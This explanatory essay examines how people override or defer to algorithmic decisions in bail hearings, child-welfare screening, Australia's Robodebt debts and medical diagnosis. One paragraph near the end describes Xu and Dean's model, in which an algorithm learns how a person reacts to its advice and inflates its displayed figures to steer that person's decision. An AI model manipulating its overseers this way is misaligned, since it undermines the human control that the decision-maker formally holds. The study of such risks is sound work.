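In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again, a rate of 17.5%. The algorithm would also have released 80, the ones with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 68 of those, of whom eight missed court or were arrested again, and detained the other 12. The algorithm's rate could have been much lower or much higher than hers, ranging from 10% if none of those 12 would have missed court or been arrested again to 25% if all of them would have.

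Real data also don't show whether detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. Angelova and colleagues first assumed that none of them would have, then that all of them would have. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

Because of the missing outcomes, judges can also expect that they will rarely have to answer for jailing someone needlessly, though they may have to answer for releasing someone who then commits a serious crime.

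### Kentucky's reform of 2011

Kentucky had risk scores before 2011, but judges did not have to use them. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the scores when first setting bail and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the default but had to give a reason, according to Albright's slides for *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*.

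Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the months after the change, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those with low or moderate scores, according to The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

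Stevenson found that the effect on the number of people in jail was smaller still. Releases rose only slightly, presumably because many of the defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have found the money anyway. Missed court dates and crime before trial both went up.

Besides habit, a lack of oversight may have contributed to the reversal. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* notes that later changes in the law gave judges more leeway to ignore recommendations, and that nobody oversaw how they used it. Judges who had to write down a reason therefore had little cause to worry that anyone would examine it. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found many judges ignoring the recommendations both in Kentucky and in Virginia, which adopted risk assessment statewide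 in 2002.

Albright's 2019 study found that judges were more likely to reject the default of release without money bail for a Black defendant with a moderate risk score than for a similar white defendant. Criminal Legal News quotes Stevenson's explanation that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk if the defendant was white and higher risk if he was Black. Stevenson's own article found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional trends. Both findings can be true because Albright measured the first bail decision and Stevenson measured who stayed in jail.

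Albright later used bail decisions in Kentucky to test whether a recommendation changes decisions even when it tells the judge nothing new. Before June 2011, judges could see risk scores but got no recommendation. Afterwards, they got one only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. If judges had cared only about the information in the scores, decisions just below the cut-off should have changed no more than those just above it. Albright found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a summary in the economics newsletter Plausibly Exogenous.

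Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to the tool's advice if a defendant released on that advice commits a crime. This is plausible, though the bail records don't contain the judges' motives. If it is right, a recommendation to detain could also make judges reluctant to release someone even when they have good grounds. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

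### Which judges do better than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues worked around the missing outcomes, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges. They recorded what share of defendants each judge released and how many of those released got into trouble. They then estimated how many would have got into trouble if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores. Holding the share fixed matters because a strict judge will see less trouble simply by releasing fewer people, which takes no skill at predicting.

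The researchers estimated the algorithm's result using the court's rota, which assigned people arrested at the same time and place to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix. If one judge released almost everyone with a score below some level, they could use her results to estimate how often people below that level misbehave, including those whom other judges would have detained. Where no judge released the whole group, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the line to a 100% release rate.

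An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

The second figure is much less certain than the first. The estimated misconduct rate if the city had released everyone is 14.7%, below the 15.9% among those the judges did release. Since judges released 83% of defendants, this estimate implies that only about 9% of those they detained would have misbehaved. That would be a remarkable failure of judgement, because the detained group contained many of the defendants with the highest scores. But the estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true rate were two standard errors higher, at 16.7%, about 21% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, and the judges as a group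 would have done better than random selection.

The comparison with the algorithm holds up better. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and calculated best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Weighting each offence by its cost to society gave a figure of 91%, so the judges weren't simply preventing the worst crimes while allowing more minor ones.

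The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, which suggests skill and not just luck. The judges in this group overrode about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar records. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree made no measurable difference to whether a judge was in it, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be.

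The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight than the weaker judges on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, and far less on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overweighted an out-of-state address, which only weakly predicts misconduct. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail other people with low scores, with no detectable improvement in their results.

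The "high-skill" group, however, can include judges who probably did worse than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were so noisy that the researchers labeled a judge high-skill if the probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so a judge with an 80% probability would qualify. The comparison of habits and backgrounds is therefore between clearly weak judges and everyone else.

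### Giving a judge the score at random

To test whether an algorithm's advice improves judges' decisions, researchers need to compare cases where the judge sees the advice with cases where the judge does not. Comparing judges with the algorithm does not answer that question. Imai and colleagues ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first randomised field experiment on a pretrial risk tool. The advice had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, and *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) notes that it did not significantly improve public safety or reduce detention.

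A later analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues points the opposite way from the mid-Atlantic results. Judges' decisions on cash bail were no more accurate with the tool's recommendations, and the tool alone would have done worse than a judge. But the two places used different tools, and the researchers measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed whether cash bail had been necessary, while Angelova and colleagues compared misconduct at a fixed release rate. A county therefore cannot safely rely on either study to decide whether its judges should defer to its own algorithm.

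### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Workers on a child-protection hotline face a harder decision in some ways, because the report they receive is often one caller's account. Since 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide whether to investigate. It estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years. For some of the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

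A software fault created a natural experiment: for a time, the system miscalculated some of the data behind the scores, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

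The students in Skitka's flight simulator mostly obeyed false prompts. The hotline workers had the caller's story and access to the family's history, and they appear to have used both. They noticed errors of a kind that full automation would have let through, and having to ask a supervisor did not stop them from acting on what they noticed. This does not show that they usually made the right decision.

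*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) draws on four years of the county's decisions and interviews with the workers. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated was 9 percentage points with the workers deciding, and would have been 20 points if the tool had decided alone. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the tool could not take into account.

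In Kentucky, overrides had put Black defendants at a disadvantage, so people with discretion can either widen or narrow a racial gap. But a narrower gap doesn't prove that the county investigated the right families, because the tool predicts removal from home, which depends on decisions by county staff and the courts. If the county closes a case without investigating, it may never learn about abuse that an investigation would have found.

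The Associated Press reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

### Giving advice only when it may help

Courts usually show judges the risk score in every case, including those where the judge would have done better without it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested a more selective approach. They recruited 1,096 people online and asked each to estimate, for each of 50 real defendants, the risk that the defendant would break their release terms. In four of the five groups, participants could see an algorithm's estimate only after giving their own, a form of cognitive forcing. One of these groups always saw it, and another saw it only when a second program, trained on earlier participants' answers, predicted that the algorithm would be closer to the truth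 than the person.

The score in the table is one minus the squared error, averaged over all answers. Someone who gives a 30% risk to a defendant who then complies has an error of 0.3 and scores 0.91.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
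| When the program predicted it would help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

The last row is an ideal that nobody could achieve, since it requires knowing the outcome in advance. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

Selective advice did better than constant advice, even though it appeared in only 37% of cases. People accepted selective advice 74% of the time, compared with 31% when they always saw advice. Part of that difference probably arose because the program chose cases where the participant's own answer was poor.

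The gain is small, though. About 30% of defendants in the data broke their release terms, so a person who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.79. People given selective advice also raised far fewer false alarms than people who always saw the estimate, but missed more of the defendants who went on to break their terms. Whether a court would want that trade-off depends on how it weighs needless detention against crime and missed hearings.

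A court would also struggle to train the second program, which has to learn from cases where the outcome shows whether the person or the algorithm was closer. Noti and Chen had such cases only because every defendant in their data had been released. The program would be least reliable for the kind of people judges usually detain.

### Warning people about the algorithm's bias

Another proposal is to show people how biased the algorithm is while they are making the decision. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans without legal training to grant or deny parole to invented candidates. Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from a simulated AI, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the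 researchers generated the charts' figures at random.

Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions, but the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates fell from 27 points when participants worked alone to 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made people fairer.

A simpler explanation is the number of questions. With eight decisions, a participant judges only four Black and four white candidates, so one lucky guess changes the gap by 25 points. The researchers ignored the direction of each gap, so chance differences could not cancel out. A participant with no racial bias who was right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 points over 16 decisions and 14 points over 32. The number of questions alone could therefore account for about 13 points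 of the observed 16-point fall. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of questions would not matter, but repeating the study with equal numbers would be a better test.

The chart did not make people significantly less likely to agree with the AI, but it lowered their usability ratings of the system from 73 to 65 out of 100.

### Restricting overrides, requiring reasons or choosing who may override

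An institution that distrusts its staff's overrides can make them harder by requiring a supervisor's approval. Allegheny County does this, and workers there still caught bad scores. But the rule covers only decisions to close a high-scoring case. Workers don't need the same approval to investigate a low-scoring family, so the rule tends to increase the number of investigations whether or not the individual overrides are sound. Approval by a second person also does not balance the errors if the requests mostly go one way. In the mid-Atlantic city, supervisors approved officers' requests that were nearly all for harsher treatment.

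A cap on the number of overrides has a similar weakness. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) used a standard test dataset to show that an overseer who may change only a limited number of recommendations can still have a large effect on what the system achieves. If a judge used a small allowance mainly against one group of defendants, the result would be seriously unfair even though the override rate looked modest.

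Kentucky required judges to give reasons for overriding risk scores, but they still gradually returned to their earlier practices. The requirement might work better if someone compared the reasons with the results. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. A court could also ask judges to name the fact behind each override. After comparing the reasons with the results in a few hundred cases, the court would see that "lives out of state" is a poor reason.

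A minority of judges beat the algorithm, but even with 62 judges and more than three years of data, the researchers could not reliably say which ones. A court that let only the best judges override the algorithm would therefore be choosing them on estimates that mixed skill with luck. It would do better to give all judges more information. Schechtman and colleagues studied advisers at Georgia State University who used an algorithm's warnings about struggling students but also met the students and asked about money, family and plans. They estimate that in two out of three interventions the advisers were plausibly using knowledge the algorithm lacked to choose which students to help, though their test cannot prove it. A judge with a five-minute video hearing has little chance to learn anything comparable.

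Xu and Dean examine a more troubling possibility, in which the algorithm learns how a person reacts to its advice and adjusts that advice to get the decision it was built to produce. In their example, a loan manager treats an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. If the algorithm displays 94% instead, the manager, who still formally makes every decision, acts as though the chance were 80%. Their model also suggests that this influence is limited, because a person who realises what is happening will stop taking the exact figures at face value, and the algorithm can then convey only a rough range.

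Any rule that reduces overrides also limits what the institution can learn. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how high-scoring defendants behave because some judges had released them against the tool's advice. If every judge had followed the tool, everyone with a score of 6 for new arrests would have stayed in jail, and the city could not have learned how many would have returned to court.

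## Australia's Robodebt scheme and its tribunal reviews

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an unlawful calculation to demand money back from people who had received welfare. The scheme, known as Robodebt, raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026). Members of an independent tribunal could overrule the computer one person at a time, as American judges can with risk scores. They rejected the calculation in most of the cases where it came up, but the government kept applying it to everyone else.

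### How averaging produced debts

Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so recipients who work must report their pay for each one. Robodebt compared those reports with annual pay from tax records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the process. The computer divided annual pay equally among the year's fortnights. If the result was higher than the pay reported for a fortnight, the person had to show that their report was right. If they did not, the department demanded back part of that fortnight's benefit.

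In an invented example, a woman has no work from July to December and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under the rules, the benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100. In January she starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of the tax year, in June, she has earned A$26,000.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
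| Actual pay | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | None claimed |
| Benefit due on her actual pay | A$500 | None claimed |
| Benefit due on her averaged pay | A$50 | None claimed |

On the averaged figures, she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850. The department assumed that such debts were the recipient's fault and added a 10% "recovery fee", bringing hers to A$6,435. In fact she owes nothing. The averaged figure is wrong for every fortnight of the year, although her annual total is right.

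Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. Carney notes that, according to the department's own data, fewer than one in ten of its clients had stable incomes.

Before Robodebt, computers looked for mismatches between benefit and tax records, and officers reviewed the most suspicious files by hand, often asking the recipient and the employer for more information, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who was then the tribunal's president. Only 7% of mismatches led to a debt (Carney, 2018, *Robo-Debt Illegality*), though officers concentrated on the strongest cases, so some of the other 93% of people may also have owed money. The department had thus treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, whereas under Robodebt it treated a mismatch as proof of a debt unless the recipient could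 show otherwise. At its peak, the system raised 20,000 debts a week, as many as officers had previously raised in a year.

The department stopped using its powers to get pay records from employers, so recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for work dating back to 2010. In most cases, recipients were the only people who checked the system's output. At one stage officials deliberately left phone numbers off the letters. If someone did not reply, the department treated the average as their real income, and could then cut their current benefits, take their tax refund or send debt collectors.

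### The legal advice of 2014

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law, which required the government to use a person's actual fortnightly income. (LSJ, a lawyers' magazine, dates the advice to November, and Kyrou to December.) LSJ reports that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found no evidence that Social Services had passed this advice to Human Services.

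In February 2015, Human Services officials sent a briefing to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister. The Royal Commission read it as acknowledging that averaging would need a change in the law. Morrison told the officials to develop the plan, but the proposal that a cabinet committee approved on 25 March mentioned neither averaging nor the need to change the law.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, deliberately misled Social Services by telling its officers that the scheme would not use averaging, although he intended averaging to be central to it. The plan's financial appeal depended on averaging, which let Human Services project about 867,000 checks and savings of roughly A$1 billion.

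The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission concluded that he knew the proposal involved averaging and had been warned that this was against the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission questioned him again and accepted his defence. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, which ministers handled during six weeks of meetings, and he relied on his officials' checklist and a briefing from the finance department. No official who gave evidence on the point said that he had asked them to avoid new legislation. This account is believable, but it describes a minister who could have stopped the proposal but had no time to examine it.

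By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry in January 2017, and Human Services paused the scheme. According to the Royal Commission, officials from Social Services did not mention the 2014 advice when they met the Ombudsman's staff that month. In February, his office asked for any legal advice. The officials then sent the 2014 advice along with new advice, and claimed that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal. They withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the claim was false.

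Lawyers Weekly reports that the new advice allowed averaging as a "last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. The Royal Commission found that someone had pressured the lawyer who gave it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the legislation, though his report did not discuss whether averaging itself was lawful. Human Services then resumed the scheme.

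The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. She had accepted the scheme in 2015 because Human Services assured her that it would not use averaging. When she learned otherwise, she defended the scheme instead of telling the Ombudsman what had happened. The Commission cleared Morrison and the three other officials of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because it had too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

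In early 2015 the government ended its deliberation too soon, without getting an independent legal opinion. An opinion would have cost very little compared with the budget measure, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks it very likely that ministers would then have refused to approve the scheme without new legislation. The Commission blames a rushed timetable, pressure from above and "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed the scheme. In 2017 the problem was concealment. The Ombudsman was still investigating, but officials kept the evidence from him. Even a careful outside reviewer can reach the wrong conclusion if the people under review choose what evidence the reviewer sees. In September 2019, nearly five years after the first legal advice, the government finally got the Solicitor-General's opinion that parts of the averaging process broke the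 law.

### Unpublished tribunal decisions

A person who disputed a debt could apply to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal after an internal review. At the tribunal's first tier, a member heard the person in private, without the department present, and did not publish the decision. Either side could then ask for a second-tier review, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision.

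Between 2016 and 2022, first-tier members made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it. Carney, who was also a tribunal member, made one of the 431 in March 2017. He had ordered the department to answer particular questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department sent nobody, and its written submissions skipped two of his questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. He ruled that an average could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times.

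The department did not appeal any of these decisions, and in later cases it did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling. The recipients who won had no reason to appeal. Those who lost could have gone to the second tier, but they had no easy way to learn that other members had ruled against averaging. In May 2018 someone in the department recommended not challenging a decision because a challenge would put the method "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

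Each ruling against a false debt was a corrective override for one person. In effect, the members had a decisional role on that debt but only an advisory role on the rule behind it, and the department could ignore their advice. Carney estimates that one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, while the 545 decisions Kyrou counts would put it at about one in 1,500. On either figure, even a tribunal that ruled correctly every time would have left more than 99.9% of the debts untouched.

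One of the officials' defences was that the department could keep using averaging because the tribunal's members disagreed with each other. This has some merit, since a first-tier member hears only one side and should not be able to stop a national scheme alone. But that was a reason to seek an authoritative ruling, which the department avoided. Its lawyers also said they had found no errors of law to challenge, but a second-tier review was a fresh look at the merits and did not require an error of law. If Carney's ruling contained no legal error, it is hard to see why the department could go on averaging.

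A manager of the appeals branch, whom The New Daily (2023) names as Ms Bundy, told the Royal Commission that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. One manager could not reasonably have done so, but the department's lawyers did review first-tier decisions, and the Royal Commission found that nobody told the head of the department about the adverse ones. Bundy also said officials had thought they could rely on tax data when they could not reach an employer, which in hindsight she called "a flawed assumption".

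### The end of averaging and the settlements

According to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. In November that year the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Several people had taken their own lives while the government was pursuing them.

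A class action forced a settlement for the whole group, which separate tribunal cases could not do. The Federal Court approved a payment of A$112 million on 11 June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme a massive failure of public administration but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The Royal Commission later uncovered more evidence, and the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement in September 2024.

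The government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original sum. The court approved this on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered, so the average payment would be around A$3,800. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, compared with the roughly A$1 billion it had hoped to save.

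### Would the reforms have forced the general question open?

Parliament replaced the tribunal with a new Administrative Review Tribunal under an Act of 2024. Kyrou describes five mechanisms meant to stop another Robodebt.

| Reform | What it could have done in 2017 | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tribunal's president must report recurring faults | Told ministers that members kept rejecting averaging | Ministers could have disagreed |
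| A Guidance and Appeals Panel can hear cases that raise wider issues | Produced a ruling on averaging that most other members had to consider | The department could have settled the case first |
| The restored Administrative Review Council can investigate | Examined averaging without needing a particular case | The Council can only recommend |
| The tribunal can order a department to attend | Brought officials to Carney's hearing to answer questions | Their answers would have concerned one debt |
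| The tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions | Let other recipients cite Carney's ruling | The president decides what is significant |

Kyrou thinks the tribunal would have taken steps to address the scheme by March 2017. He accepts that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering each applicant a good settlement, but the president could have alerted ministers and the Council at the same time. A department cannot end a Council inquiry by paying one person, so the Council is more useful than its lack of power suggests. The government had stopped funding the old Council in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

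The panel would probably have forced a general answer on whether averaging was lawful if the department had let a case proceed to a decision. Publication would have been harder to avoid, since the department could not have settled every case in advance without giving up the debts. The reporting duty and the power to summon officials would have drawn attention to averaging but would not have resolved whether it was lawful.

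Carney is less confident in the reforms. He thinks they serve individual complainants well, but compares relying on them against mass errors to fighting a plague of grasshoppers with a child's popgun. The tribunal can notice a pattern only if enough people apply, and very few did. Speed is also a problem because none of the five mechanisms suspends a scheme while the general question is open. At its peak rate, Robodebt could have raised another 260,000 debts while a panel took three months to decide.

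Inside government, budget proposals must now also state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question. In 2015 this requirement might have alerted ministers to the lawyers' objection, but only if officials had described the scheme honestly. Withnell denied that the scheme would use averaging, and officials later told the Ombudsman that the 2014 advice was about something else. They could have used the same excuse to leave the advice out of the budget papers.

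The Royal Commission also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. Since 2025, public servants have had a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, who has stronger rights to see their records. Had these rules applied earlier, officials would have taken a greater risk by staying silent about the 2014 advice, and the Ombudsman could have obtained the lawyers' instructions more easily.

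### The law on automated decisions in 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a general law on automated decisions, with published rules and algorithms, and a body to audit such decisions. According to Carney, the government had proposed neither by the end of 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would ban unlawful automation and require risk assessments, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

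A ban alone would not have stopped Robodebt, which was already unlawful. Publishing the calculation might have brought the criticism of late 2016 forward by a year or so, but officials ignored that criticism for three more years. An auditor with access to the legal advice and the power to report publicly would have had a better chance of stopping the scheme. For now, outsiders often cannot tell which agencies automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found only four that disclosed doing so.

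Another bill, which has passed the Senate but not the lower house, would let human assessors override the tool that classifies older people for care funding. Since November 2025, assessors have had to accept the tool's classifications, even when it assigned a lower level of support to someone whose health had worsened. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time of a Senate inquiry. An override would help the people whose assessors used it, but unless someone compares the overrides and looks for a common cause, the tool could keep producing the same error for everyone else, as Robodebt did.

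## Doctors, diagnostic AI and consensus panels

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a study by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), most participants did not notice that a diagnostic AI was getting steadily worse. A doctor who works with such a system sees every answer it gives about their patients. That ought to make its failures easier to catch than the errors in Robodebt, most of which never reached a tribunal member who could have corrected them.

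### An AI that got worse at heart sounds

The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation tests. In fact, the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that it would fail on a schedule.

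| Block of ten sounds | AI's right answers | AI's false alarms | Abnormal sounds the AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the on-screen graphs also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something had broken.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half first listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The second method is a form of cognitive forcing, which the researchers expected to help people catch the AI's errors. This group's initial answers also show how well people did without the AI.

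Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Unaided accuracy did not change significantly, so the later sounds were probably no harder. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than participants had done unaided. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 18 said so.

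Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. The AI was wrong about every sound in that block, and participants who judged first had often reached the correct answer before switching to the AI's wrong one.

Whether judging first did harm is less certain. The groups differed by 12.5 percentage points in the last block, but with 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the standard error of that gap is about 7 points, so chance could have produced it. In a statistical test across all four blocks, the changes in the groups' accuracy did differ, though only modestly.

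### Why a first judgement may not be enough

Earlier evidence had favoured cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make choices about meal ingredients with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, people in these three cognitive forcing groups followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who simply received the AI's answer with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this overreliance.

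The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results. The AI in the meal experiment made mistakes at a steady rate, whereas the heart-sound AI deteriorated after the participants had read that it was 96% accurate. Doctors can also easily doubt what they hear when listening for a heart murmur. And a comparison between two groups of 24 could have missed a modest overall benefit.

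The promise of 96% accuracy may matter most. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly, believes the AI gets 96% right, and assumes that their errors are independent. The probability that the AI is right and the doctor wrong is 0.96 × 0.2, or 0.192, while the probability of the reverse is 0.04 × 0.8, or 0.032. When they disagree, the AI is six times as likely to be right, so the doctor would be sensible to switch. Judging first gave the participants no reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's.

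The number of disagreements could have warned them that the AI was failing. This doctor should disagree with a 96%-accurate AI about roughly two sounds in ten, and with an AI that is always wrong about eight in ten. If the AI were as accurate as promised, eight or more disagreements in a block of ten would happen only about once in 5,000 blocks. The earlier decline to 60% accuracy is harder to detect. The doctor should then expect about four disagreements in ten, but a 96%-accurate AI would produce at least that many in one block out of six. Over 100 sounds, the doctor should expect 44 disagreements at 60% accuracy and 22 at 96%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

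A busy doctor is unlikely to keep such a tally, but a hospital could keep one for all its doctors. It would need to record what they thought before they saw the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing produces that record, so it could be useful even if it does not help the individual doctor resist a wrong answer. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers may be better able than doctors to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once.

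The participants seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion from the disagreements. Those who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers, even though these were no less accurate, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants began to doubt themselves before doubting the AI. Tiredness could also explain the drop in confidence, since everyone heard the blocks in the same order.

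### Two readings and a consensus discussion

Breast screening programmes routinely collect independent judgements. In Sweden, two radiologists each read a woman's mammogram, a breast X-ray, without seeing the other's decision. If both find it normal, she gets a letter saying so. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists, not necessarily the same two, discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for more imaging. If the new images still look suspicious, she has a biopsy.

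One reader can therefore send a scan to the discussion but cannot recall the woman on their own, and a reader who sees nothing wrong cannot prevent the other's concern from being discussed. European guidelines recommend double reading, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, but a shortage of breast radiologists makes it hard to sustain in several countries. Clinics in the United States do not routinely use double reading (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

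The second reading helps, but less than two independent readings would. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers a programme in which an arbitrator decided on flagged scans. The first reader caught 63.5% of cancers and the second 67.8%. If they had missed cancers independently, at least one of them would have caught about 88%, but the whole process caught 74%. The arbitrators recognised 91% of the cancers that reached them, so they account for only a small part of the shortfall. Most of it arose because the two readers missed the same cancers, some of which were probably invisible on the image.

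Discussion can also dismiss a justified suspicion. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined interval cancers, which appear between two screenings, in a Swiss programme. Consensus conferences had discussed 26.1% of these women at the previous screening, compared with about 10% of all cases normally. Radiologists had investigated 13.5% of the women further without finding cancer. That leaves about 12.6% whom the conferences had cleared on the existing images. Some of their cancers may not have existed yet, but the women originally flagged as suspicious were clearly at higher risk.

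### How panels treated scans that only the AI flagged

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital that added an AI as a third independent reader. Two radiologists and the AI read the scans of 55,581 women, and the radiologists did so without knowing the AI's result. Any of the three could send a scan to the consensus discussion, where the panel could see the AI's score and the area it had marked.

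The radiologists' flags alone led to 250 cancer diagnoses. One radiologist plus the AI would have led to 261, the AI alone to 246, and all three readers together led to 269. The trial could not count the cancers that all three missed, because women whom no reader flagged had no further tests.

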